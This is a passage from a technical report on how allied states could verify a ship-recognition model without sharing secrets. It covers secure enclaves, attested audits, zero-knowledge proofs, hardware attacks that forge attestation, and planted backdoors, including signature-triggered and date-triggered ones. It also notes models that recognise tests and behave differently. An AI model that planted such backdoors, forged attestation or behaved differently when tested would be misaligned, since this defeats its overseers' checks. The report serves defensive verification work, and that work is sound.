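3. As the software loads, each layer takes a hash of the next layer before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The chip signs a report of the measurements, which is the attestation. The report includes a random number supplied by the person who asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, and only that enclave can open data encrypted with it.
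5. Outsiders rebuild the software from its published source code and compare their hashes with the measurements.
6. Each side checks the report for itself and sends its secrets only if every measurement matches.

The comparison with rebuilt software depends on reproducible builds, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. A single honest engineer who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. If builds were not reproducible, the hash would show that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.

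Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, because the processor's firmware is secret. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already have to trust the chip maker's signature, and because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. This should reassure a bank more than a foreign government, since an intelligence service might be content with a weakness in every copy. Crypto AG, which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned, sold weakened encryption machines to foreign governments for decades.

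The software inside the enclave must also not undo the protection. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) points out that administrators of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage groups of computers, can enter a protected machine and read sensitive data. The paper's own design gives the decryption keys only to the measured application, so an administrator who enters the machine still can't get them.

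Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover the GPU and its connection to the main processor. An Nvidia GPU signs its own report, and the person checking it uses Nvidia's online services to look up the correct measurements and check whether Nvidia has revoked any certificates. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs. The largest models need this because they don't fit on one GPU.

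The enclave pilots cite a slowdown of less than 5 percent, but Schambach and colleagues measured a gap of 35 to 63 percent in output per second between the protected and ordinary modes of an Nvidia H200 running a small language model. The gap narrowed when the machine handled more requests at once. B could easily accept this slowdown when testing with recorded images, but A might not want it on a patrol aircraft.

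### Limiting code that the other side can't read

An enclave is simple to use if both sides can read all the software. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the enclave's signed report to confirm that it is running that program, then enters their balance.

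A model's owner usually can't publish all its code, because it contains trade secrets. In the approach of Trask and colleagues, the owner blacks out the secret passages, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that they use only operations on an approved list. This is practical because even an original model's code consists largely of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, that come from public libraries like PyTorch and don't send anything over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send the test questions out of the enclave, even though it doesn't know what the code computes. An evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

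The list of permitted operations controls where data can go, but it doesn't guarantee that the calculation is honest. A program built entirely from permitted arithmetic could still detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. B's hidden code could also use simple multiplication to disguise some of A's weights as test scores. A would have to guard against this by limiting what leaves the enclave.

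### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried the method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Both sides used public material in place of their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an enclave that ran on Microsoft's cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Each organisation first offered a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real material. Both organisations then read and approved the test code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, moved the model and the questions into the enclave, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut the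 enclave down.

With everyone on one call, writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. Two companies or governments with real secrets would presumably take much longer. The participants asked for something as simple as the padlock that shows a website is secure.

The secrecy was also incomplete. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, nevertheless conclude from this trial and an earlier one with a video platform that model owners can no longer use secrecy as a conclusive excuse for refusing access. This trial is weak evidence for that because it used GPT-2 and five public questions, so there was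 nothing to steal. It could show that the steps work, but not whether a company's security staff would allow a valuable model to be evaluated this way.

### The Gemini pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that outside organisations had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on questions that Google could not see. The model was one of Google's smaller ones.

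The first evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit institute that studies AI auditing. It used a reserve of prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety test produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

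The enclave for the AVERI test was a rented machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and a single H100. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, one side starts the enclave and pays for it, but its only privilege is that it can switch the enclave off. Both sides ask the machine for a signed report, and they can exchange mock versions if their code has to fit together. They upload their material, some of it blacked out, and review what they can see of each other's code. Nothing runs until both approve. They also decide in advance whether one or both will receive the results.

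OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw the weights and that Google never saw the prompts or the answers. OpenMined has an interest in the result and lists Google among its early funders. Staff of all the participating organisations wrote the technical report, which gives the hardware, the procedure and the remaining problems, but no scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the model did, or whether it did worse than in tests whose questions Google could have seen. That comparison would have helped show how much difference the secrecy makes.

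### What the evaluators had to accept

The technical report describes three gaps between the design and the pilot. The first is that some of Gemini's code was neither open to inspection nor limited by the approved list. To close this gap, Google's engineers would have had to rewrite Gemini's software to use only open-source operations, which they judged too big a job for the project. AVERI knew about the gap and accepted it.

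Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the software. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected measurements, and someone outside the project has validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets a different file.

Google's role in the attestation matters most, because its services signed and verified the report in the pilot. Ideally, each side would check the report itself, without relying on a central service. An enclave's guarantees depend on the assumption that the company running the computer won't collude with the company that made the chip. In the pilot, Google ran the computer, owned the model under test and vouched for the software, so AVERI and Singapore still had to trust it a good deal.

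The pilot was still an improvement on sending the prompts to Google in the ordinary way. To read them, Google would have had to subvert its own security product, which many people inside the company might notice. In an ordinary test, the prompts can be exposed just because someone forgets to switch off a log. The pilot's protection may be enough for two companies worried mainly about accidents, but allies worried about each other's intelligence services need more.

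The US government is also interested in the method. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), published by NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced a joint research agreement on 27 March. CAISI and OpenMined will study how to test AI when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, for reasons that may include national security. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't mention military models or foreign governments, but the method would be easier to propose for an allied system if CAISI were already used to it from civil work.

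### Attacks on the chips

Between the two pilots, researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine can defeat its enclave cheaply. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a small device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000.

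The device exploits a trade-off in the design. To protect much larger memories than before, chip makers adopted encryption that always scrambles the same data at the same location in the same way, so someone who watches the traffic for long enough can learn to recognise the data. The researchers used this to extract a signing key from an Intel machine with all its security updates, which let them sign false reports for any computer. They also ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check.

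A team from the universities of Leuven and Birmingham had announced a related attack, Battering RAM, a month earlier. KU Leuven says the attack costs less than 50 euros and leaves no trace. Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, whereas TEE.fail works on the current type.

The chip makers did not dispute the findings, but replied that they had never promised to stop an attacker with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. SecurityWeek reports that after the Battering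 RAM attack, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically.

AMD has been more flexible about other attacks. In December 2025 it issued fixes for one that required physical access, even though it considered the attack out of scope, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. It also treats software-only attacks as its responsibility. In 2026 researchers described one called Fabricked, which lets whoever runs the machine read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released or scheduled fixes but mentions only a possible loss of integrity. Another 2026 paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation reports of one AMD server chip, so even a report that a machine is fully updated may be false.

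The Gemini pilot combined Intel's enclave technology with Nvidia's, a combination that Chuang and colleagues had defeated in TEE.fail ten months before the announcement. That doesn't mean anyone attacked the pilot, since the machine was in a guarded Google data centre. But the technical report still says that a cloud provider could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory, which is too strong a claim after TEE.fail.

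### When a state holds the machine

The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, because the data centre has guards and the company would lose customers if it attacked its own machines. It is much less reasonable for two governments, because the government that holds the machine may be the party the other wants to keep out. KU Leuven names large-scale government surveillance and maintenance staff as ways an attacker might reach a server. A state also has far better equipment than the researchers had, and could work on the machine for months.

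If A holds the machine, B should assume that A could read B's pictures if it wanted to. B should also doubt the signed report, because once A had extracted a key from one suitable chip, it could make up the results and send a convincing report from a computer with no enclave. If B holds the machine, A risks exposing the weights to B.

Several groups now want to prove where a machine is as well as what it runs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a scheme in which an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of every chip it owns. A user checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that the chip is on the organisation's list. A key stolen from another machine won't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to its own chip. The extra check takes a few milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors.

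These certificates would protect B against an outsider posing as A, but not against A itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves physical security to the organisation. B already knows that the computer is in A's building, and is worried for that reason.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that don't fully trust one another, comes closer to what allies need. Its members keep a shared register of where each chip is. They may send people to witness the installation, and they add a machine only by majority vote. Sakurai considers this slow and expensive. It would be for a cloud company with thousands of servers, but A and B might need only one server.

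| Where the machine is | Who could tamper with it | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A's building | A | B's pictures, and the truth of the results |
| B's building | B | A's weights |
| A third ally's building | The third ally, alone or with A or B | Both sides' secrets |
| A room that A and B guard together | Neither alone, if the guards and seals work | Much less, but both must keep staff there |

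The jointly guarded room looks the most promising. The physical attacks require someone to fit a device inside the computer, and two sets of guards could prevent that with seals and photographs like those Britain and Norway used in their warhead exercises. The machine needs joint guarding only while it contains secrets, perhaps for a few days. Afterwards, A and B could destroy the memory and disks together. They would still have to guard against software-only attacks by installing updates and cutting the machine off from outside networks.

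### Whose chips, whose software, whose results

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the cryptographer Schneier describes an enclave as a way to separate the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. If A is the United States, it could easily end up with influence over all three. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so A might own the model, hold the machine and have legal power over the company whose signature B relies on. This is close to the collusion that the enclave's guarantee assumes won't happen. No public evidence shows that a chip maker has given a government its signing keys, but B couldn't detect it if one had.

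Two European allies wouldn't have that power over an American chip maker, so they could probably trust the chips to protect their secrets from each other, though not from the United States. A non-American design would be a useful alternative. The British company Arm has one, but Sakurai had to test it on a simulated processor because nobody was selling the hardware yet. For now, A and B could at least buy several machines on the open market and choose one at random, as the Los Alamos researchers proposed for warhead detectors, though this wouldn't help against a weakness in every chip of that model.

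Neither ally should supply the software alone. OpenMined's code is public, so B could read it or ask another ally to, but a proper review takes a lot of work. The security company NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, a system that runs AI in protected hardware, and that review left out the underlying AMD-based platform. A small ally could not do this for every release, but it could rely on a trusted partner's review and then rebuild the software to confirm that the enclave was running the reviewed version. A classified computer would also need its own copy of the data that chip makers supply online, such as lists of revoked certificates, because it couldn't connect to the internet.

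A and B should settle who approves the results before either knows what they are. If A could look at the score and then decide whether to release it, B would hear about the model only when it had done well. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to the 2024 pilot, the model's owner could refuse any question. They want laws to override some refusals, but no legislature has authority over both A and B. The two allies would have to specify in their agreement which results to release, and have the enclave release them automatically, whether good or bad.

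The list also determines how much of the model could leak. Suppose the enclave releases 20 error rates, for different ships and weather, each with three digits. Each rate has 1,000 possible values, so together they can carry about 200 bits (20 × log₂ 1,000). A model with 100 million weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 billion bits. Even if B's hidden code used every digit to leak the weights, extracting the whole model would take about eight million such reports. But 200 bits are enough to reveal one valuable secret, such as the exact score at which a ship counts as hostile, so A would still want to read most of B's code.

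B would learn less from those 20 numbers than from a visit to A's laboratory, where it could look at each mistake and ask what caused it. B's analysts could make up some of the difference by sorting their pictures into narrower groups before the test, such as fishing boats at dusk and ferries in fog. Each extra group would make the results more useful to B, but could also let B's code smuggle out slightly more information. The results would also apply only to the weights that A loaded into the enclave that day, which might differ from those on its patrol aircraft.

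## Attested audits: proving that the tested model is the one in use

Suppose nation A's ship-recognition model passes nation B's test in an enclave on Monday. On Tuesday a technician loads a model onto A's patrol aircraft, and the model's labels start to appear on the map that B's captain uses. If the technician picked the wrong file, or A compressed the model to fit the aircraft's smaller computer, the model in use is not the one that passed B's test, and the captain can't tell from the map.

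A could also switch models on purpose. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes fairwashing, in which a company shows its auditors an unbiased model and gives its customers a biased one. Companies that sell access to AI models can also save money by secretly substituting a smaller one. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), statistical tests of a service's answers fail to detect this if the substitute produces 20 percent of the answers or fewer. B probably couldn't detect such a substitution by studying A's labels either.

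### How an attested audit works

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that ties a test result to one exact model and then checks, whenever someone uses the model, that it is the one tested. Both the test and the later use run in secure enclaves.

The first stage is optional and helps when the enclave for the audit has too little memory for the full model. The owner loads the full model into an enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions, signs a record that the smaller one was made from the full one, and returns the smaller one to the owner in encrypted form.

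For the audit, the owner uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and test data. The test code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the enclave, so that it can't interfere with the audit record, and it produces a single overall result. The enclave then signs a record that ties this result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data, publishes the record in a public register, and shuts down.

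When someone later wants to use the model, a new enclave downloads the audit record and includes it in its own attestation. The owner loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the record. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted input and receives an answer and another signed record, which links the model, the input, the answer and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use these records in court to prove that an audited model was driving. A board of inquiry like the one into the Tornado could use them to establish which version of a model had labelled an aircraft as hostile, but not why it did so. The hash check also catches honest mistakes, such as the technician using the wrong file.

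The protocol lets A audit the compressed model and then field the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. The signed record proves how A made the compressed version, but not that both versions label ships the same way, so B should insist that A audit the version it will use. The hashes should also cover the threshold for "hostile" and the sensor software. Otherwise, B could be as unsure of what the enclave had tested as allies were with Alvis.

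The published design also contains an error. In the text, the enclave signs the result together with the hashes, but in the step-by-step listing it signs only the hashes. If a system were built exactly to that listing, someone could attach a different score to a genuine signature. B's engineers could easily fix this, but they would have to notice it first.

A and B would not want a public register of military test results, so each could keep a copy of a private one. The protocol doesn't protect against someone cutting the enclave's connection, so A could stop a bad result from reaching the register. B would at least know that an audit had started and that no result had arrived.

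### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested how well it answered multiple-choice questions, summarized news articles, and replied to users who sometimes tried to provoke toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model outside the enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

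| | Enclave, 4-bit | Same number of processor cores, no enclave, 4-bit | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself seems to have made little difference to the answers. The scores of 51.4 and 52.6 percent differ by less than the margin of error, which is more than four points either way for a test of 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between these scores and the GPU's to the compressed model's lower precision and the shorter text it could take in at once. The marking program also couldn't read the format of some of the compressed model's answers. With those excluded, the model scored 57.4 percent.

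Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU, and was about 110 times slower. The paper's headline figure, that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, is lower because it uses the $2.61 cost of running the model on an ordinary processor outside the enclave.

Most of that penalty comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 in which speed fell by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4 percent with one. Even at the prototype's prices, a million tokens of testing would cost $58, a negligible sum for a defence ministry.

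Trust in the hardware is a bigger problem than cost. The prototype's users have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave technology and runs the computers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. That makes a false result harder to pass off, but it gives a thief more machines to attack. Breaking one enclave is enough to leak the model and the test data.

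For allies, the live check is also harder to protect than the audit. A and B could guard a test machine together for a few days, but not a computer that flies on A's patrol aircraft for years. If A extracted the signing key from that computer, it could run any model and still send B's captain a valid attestation.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip. A would first publish a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights, similar to a hash. Each time the model labelled a picture, A's computer would also produce a proof that the committed weights, applied to that picture, gave that label. B's computer could check the proof without having the weights.

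Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, does this by turning the model's calculation into a list of equations. Additions and multiplications convert directly, but for more complicated functions the system looks up values in tables of 65,536 entries. It then proves separately that each layer was calculated correctly. Each proof is tied to hashes of the numbers entering and leaving the layer, and the checker confirms that every layer starts with the numbers the previous one produced. For a 32-layer model, Wang puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 3 in 10^37, if the underlying cryptography is sound.

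Until recently such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at 111 tokens per second on one GPU. It reaches that speed by proving 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows the passage. A batch therefore takes nearly four minutes, or about nine seconds per checked token.

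Solberg's own system, Sable, checks every token of a reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. If A's aircraft labelled 300 ships a day, B could reconstruct the model in about two months.

Other systems save time by proving only a random sample of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate results before learning which parts to prove, like a host who must prepare every warhead detector before the inspector chooses one. Song's FlashProve-Next also samples, and with its default settings a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without being caught. That is enough to stop a company from routing whole replies to a cheaper model, but a captain deciding whether to fire depends on one particular label, which could be among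 the replaced tokens. Lowering the share that could be replaced undetected from half to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much proving work.

| System | Parameters | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 system cited in *DiFR* | 7 billion | 2,646 s per token | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025), cited by Solberg | 0.12 billion | About 22 s | Yes |
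| NanoZK, by Wang | 0.12 billion | About 14 minutes, projected | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 blocks | No |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | 400.7 billion | About 9 s per checked token | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next, by Song | 0.6 billion | 450 s for a sampled check | Intended to, but not fully proved |

These times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they give only a rough idea of which system is fastest. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran zkLLM, an older system, and estimated about 25 minutes for 32 layers, almost twice the time zkLLM's makers reported for a 13-billion-parameter model. The rerun used a different version of the software and a different type of GPU.

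A ship-recognition model with 100 million weights would be about the size of the model whose output zkGPT proved in 22 seconds. If proofs about pictures took as long, B's captain could have a proof within a minute of seeing the label. Proving the results of a full test on 3,000 pictures would take about 18 hours.

### The whole-number version of a model

GPUs round their results slightly, and the rounding can change with details such as how many requests they are handling at once. A proof needs exact numbers, so most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Its outputs can differ from the original's. Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model produced the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of cases.

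If A tested the original model and then produced proofs about the whole-number version, B would again have a test result for one model and labels from another. A would therefore have to both test and field the whole-number version. FlashProve-Next avoids this requirement by proving that the sampled parts of the ordinary calculation stayed within normal rounding error.

### What each method asks B to trust

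Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster check that takes milliseconds. The owner commits to the value of every neuron in the network during one calculation. The checker picks an output neuron at random, recomputes it from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the process back to the input. They tested the check on a language model and on image classifiers, which resemble a ship-recognition model. In these tests, it caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original. But it isn't designed to detect a model that differs only slightly, and it reveals some of the weights.

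| Method | What B has to trust | What A reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A's signed statement | A | Nothing |
| Attested audit | The chip maker, whoever holds the machine, and the enclave's software | The agreed results |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and B's own checking program | In some systems, the network's size and shape |
| Random check of neurons | That nobody finds a way to fake the values | Some of the weights |
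| Running the model itself | Its own computer | All the weights |

Of the methods that don't require A to hand over its weights, a zero-knowledge proof requires the least trust from B, but it can't replace a double-blind test. Wang's system hides the weights from B, but A has to run the model on the pictures and so can see them. That doesn't matter on patrol, when A's own aircraft takes the pictures, but in a test A would see B's secret pictures.

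A proof also shows only which model produced a label, and that model could be a bad one. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a network looks large but has weights so simple that it does little real computation, yet its proofs are still valid.

A and B could therefore audit the model in an enclave and rely on proofs during patrols. The enclave would sit in a room that both guard, and during the audit it would compute the commitment from the same file of weights that it tested. The aircraft's proofs would refer to that commitment, so the aircraft would not need a trusted chip. Nobody appears to have built this combination for a military model.

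### When A updates the model every week

Suppose A retrains its ship-recognition model every week. Each version has a new hash, so the previous version's audit record doesn't apply to it. The hash doesn't show how much the model has changed, because correcting one weight alters the hash as completely as replacing the whole model. Under the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave on the aircraft would shut down when A loaded the new version, and B's captain would get no labels until someone had audited that version. A could keep the old version in service until then, but the captain would keep seeing mistakes that A already knew how to fix.

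Repeating the full audit every week is the safest choice, and it might not take much work. In OpenMined's 2024 trial, people spent almost all the time agreeing on the test. If A and B kept the same test code, they would have little left to discuss. B could also reuse most of its pictures, since they stay secret in the enclave. It should still replace some regularly, because A learns a little from each score.

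Random error in the test results would cause more trouble. If B kept to the test that allows no false alarms on 3,000 harmless ships, an excellent model, averaging one false alarm per 10,000 ships, would fail 26 percent of the time, which would delay good updates needlessly. A bad model, averaging one per 1,000, would pass 5 percent of the time. If A submitted a version that bad every week for a year, and B used new pictures each time, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93 percent.

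A larger test would delay fewer good updates. If B tested 4,750 ships and allowed one false alarm, a bad version would have the same 5 percent chance of passing, but the excellent model would fail only 8 percent of the time. To catch several bad versions in a row, B could combine the results from several weeks, since successive versions probably make similar mistakes.

B could instead approve a range of changes in advance. Schnabl and colleagues note that their preparation stage could cover fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. An enclave would start from the audited model, run an agreed training program for a limited time, and sign a record linking the old hash to the new one. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is an attempt to prove facts about training without trusted hardware. Its proofs took 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each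 covered a sample of only 512 tokens, far less than a training run uses.

A record of how A changed the model doesn't show what the new version does, and counting the changed answers doesn't show much either. Solberg's whole-number version of another model, Qwen3-32B, chose a different token from the original about 18 percent of the time but scored only 1.4 points lower on a standard multiple-choice test. B should therefore limit the changed answers that could get someone killed. An enclave could run the old and new versions on the same pictures and list only the ships whose label switched between "harmless" and "hostile", which might leave B's analysts a dozen pictures to check instead of thousands. The old version should be the last one that passed a full audit, or small changes could add up unnoticed over the weeks.

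The quickest option is for B to accept A's word. A would send B the new hash and a signed statement that the version had passed A's own tests. Song rejects such statements from AI companies because they come from the party that might be cheating. An ally is usually more trustworthy, but A could test in good faith and still miss a fault that appears only in B's waters. Attestation would still help, because B would see the hash change even if A forgot to announce the update.

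A sensible agreement might combine all of these. The enclave could compare versions every week and run a full audit every three months, or sooner if too many labels changed. For an urgent fix, B could accept A's word for a week, much like the EU's interim approvals of encryption products.

### A ship out of contact

Suppose B's ship loses its satellite link for three weeks but can still receive labels by radio when one of A's aircraft is nearby. The ship can check most of the evidence without a network. Before sailing, it would store a list of approved hashes and the chip maker's public certificates. The aircraft's enclave would send its attestation, which includes the audit record, and the ship's computer would check the signatures and compare the hashes with the stored list.

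If A has updated the aircraft's model since the ship lost contact, the new hash won't be on the ship's list. The aircraft could carry an approval signed by B's evaluators, which the ship could check with a key it already has. Without that approval, the captain should treat the labels as coming from an untested model, even if the update was good.

The ship might not hear that an approval has been cancelled. Suppose B's evaluators discover that the approved version marks ferries as hostile in fog. They cancel the approval, but the ship doesn't get the message, and the old signatures still look valid. An aircraft could bring a signed list of cancellations, but this would help only if the aircraft had been in contact more recently than the ship.

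B could limit the danger by giving every approval an expiry date. If approvals lasted a week, the ship would rely on a cancelled version for a week at most, but it could then spend the other two weeks without approved labels. If they lasted a month, it would keep its labels but might use a faulty model the whole time. To make expiry less abrupt, B could let the captain use expired labels to decide where to look but require a second source before firing.

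With zero-knowledge proofs, the ship would not need to store the chip maker's certificates, but the proofs can be large. A 9,600-bit-per-second radio link would take 69 seconds to send one of Wang's proofs for a 12-layer model, at about 83 kilobytes, and more than four hours to send one of FlashProve's, at 18.8 megabytes. The proofs could be stored on the aircraft and retrieved after landing, which would help an inquiry but would be too late for the captain to use.

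## Hidden behaviour that tests may miss

An attested audit can show nation B that the ship-recognition model in use is the one it tested, but not that the test found everything wrong with it. The model may have an ordinary fault that none of B's test pictures revealed, or a backdoor that someone planted. A clean test is good evidence against common faults, but very poor evidence that the model has no backdoor.

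### What 3,000 passes show

Suppose the model wrongly marks a harmless ship as hostile with probability p. If the ships are independent of one another, its chance of getting through n of them without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that B can't reasonably rule out after a clean test, B works out where that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. So B needs 3,000 ships without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most one in a thousand. For a limit of one in a million, it would need three million ships.

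The 95 percent figure applies to the test, not to this particular model. A model with a worse rate would pass at most 5 percent of the time, but the chance that a model that passed is bad also depends on how often nation A produces bad models.

The limit applies only to ships and conditions like those in the test. If 60 of the 3,000 ships were fishing boats at dusk, B's limit for them is 3/60, or one in twenty. If none of the pictures showed fog, the test sets no limit for fog.

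### A trigger that a random test won't contain

Suppose someone has trained the model to label any ship "neutral" when the last binary digits of 32 particular pixels' brightness values, one from each pixel, form a secret pattern. Nobody looking at the picture would notice the pattern. About one ordinary picture in 4.3 billion (2^32) would match it by chance, so a test on 3,000 pictures would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of triggering this backdoor. B's estimate of the error rate on ordinary traffic would still be correct, but the attacker could add the pattern to any picture and get the wrong label almost every time.

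An attacker would need control of the sensor's software to set individual pixels. An enemy at sea would instead need a physical trigger, such as an arrangement of radar reflectors on the deck, that worked at different distances and in bad weather. A trigger that tolerates such variation would probably also work in slightly different forms. This improves B's odds of finding it by chance, though not by much if B has no idea what to look for.

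A trigger can also be something ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes language models that behave well in tests and turn harmful when the prompt gives a particular year as the current one. If A's software attached the date and position to each picture, a backdoor could activate only in a certain month or strait. B can partly guard against this by rerunning its recorded pictures with false dates and positions. A language model that can recognise a test may not need a trigger. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening.

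### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test, so B cannot count on a cleverer test to find them. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers a way to change the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the model always approves the loan.

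Their first construction works on any classifier and defeats a tester with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

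Even if B recovered some of the altered pictures after an incident, it couldn't use them to make new ones that trigger this backdoor. But according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), someone with access to the model's weights could easily find the signature checker by inspecting them.

The second construction works even against a tester with white-box access, who has the model's weights and training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the training program picks the first set of weights at random and never changes them. The attacker replaces these weights with others that look random but contain a secret direction. Adding that direction to any input reverses the model's answer. Telling the two sets of weights apart would require solving a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe is too hard for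 any computer. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network depends on a different hard problem.

The attacker in this second case runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A could therefore prove to B that it had trained the ship model as promised and still have planted a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. To generate them together, A and B could each choose a number in secret, exchange hashes of the numbers, then reveal the numbers and combine them. This works when the training follows a fixed procedure, but an ally's work is much harder to check when its engineers make judgements throughout.

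### What the proofs leave open

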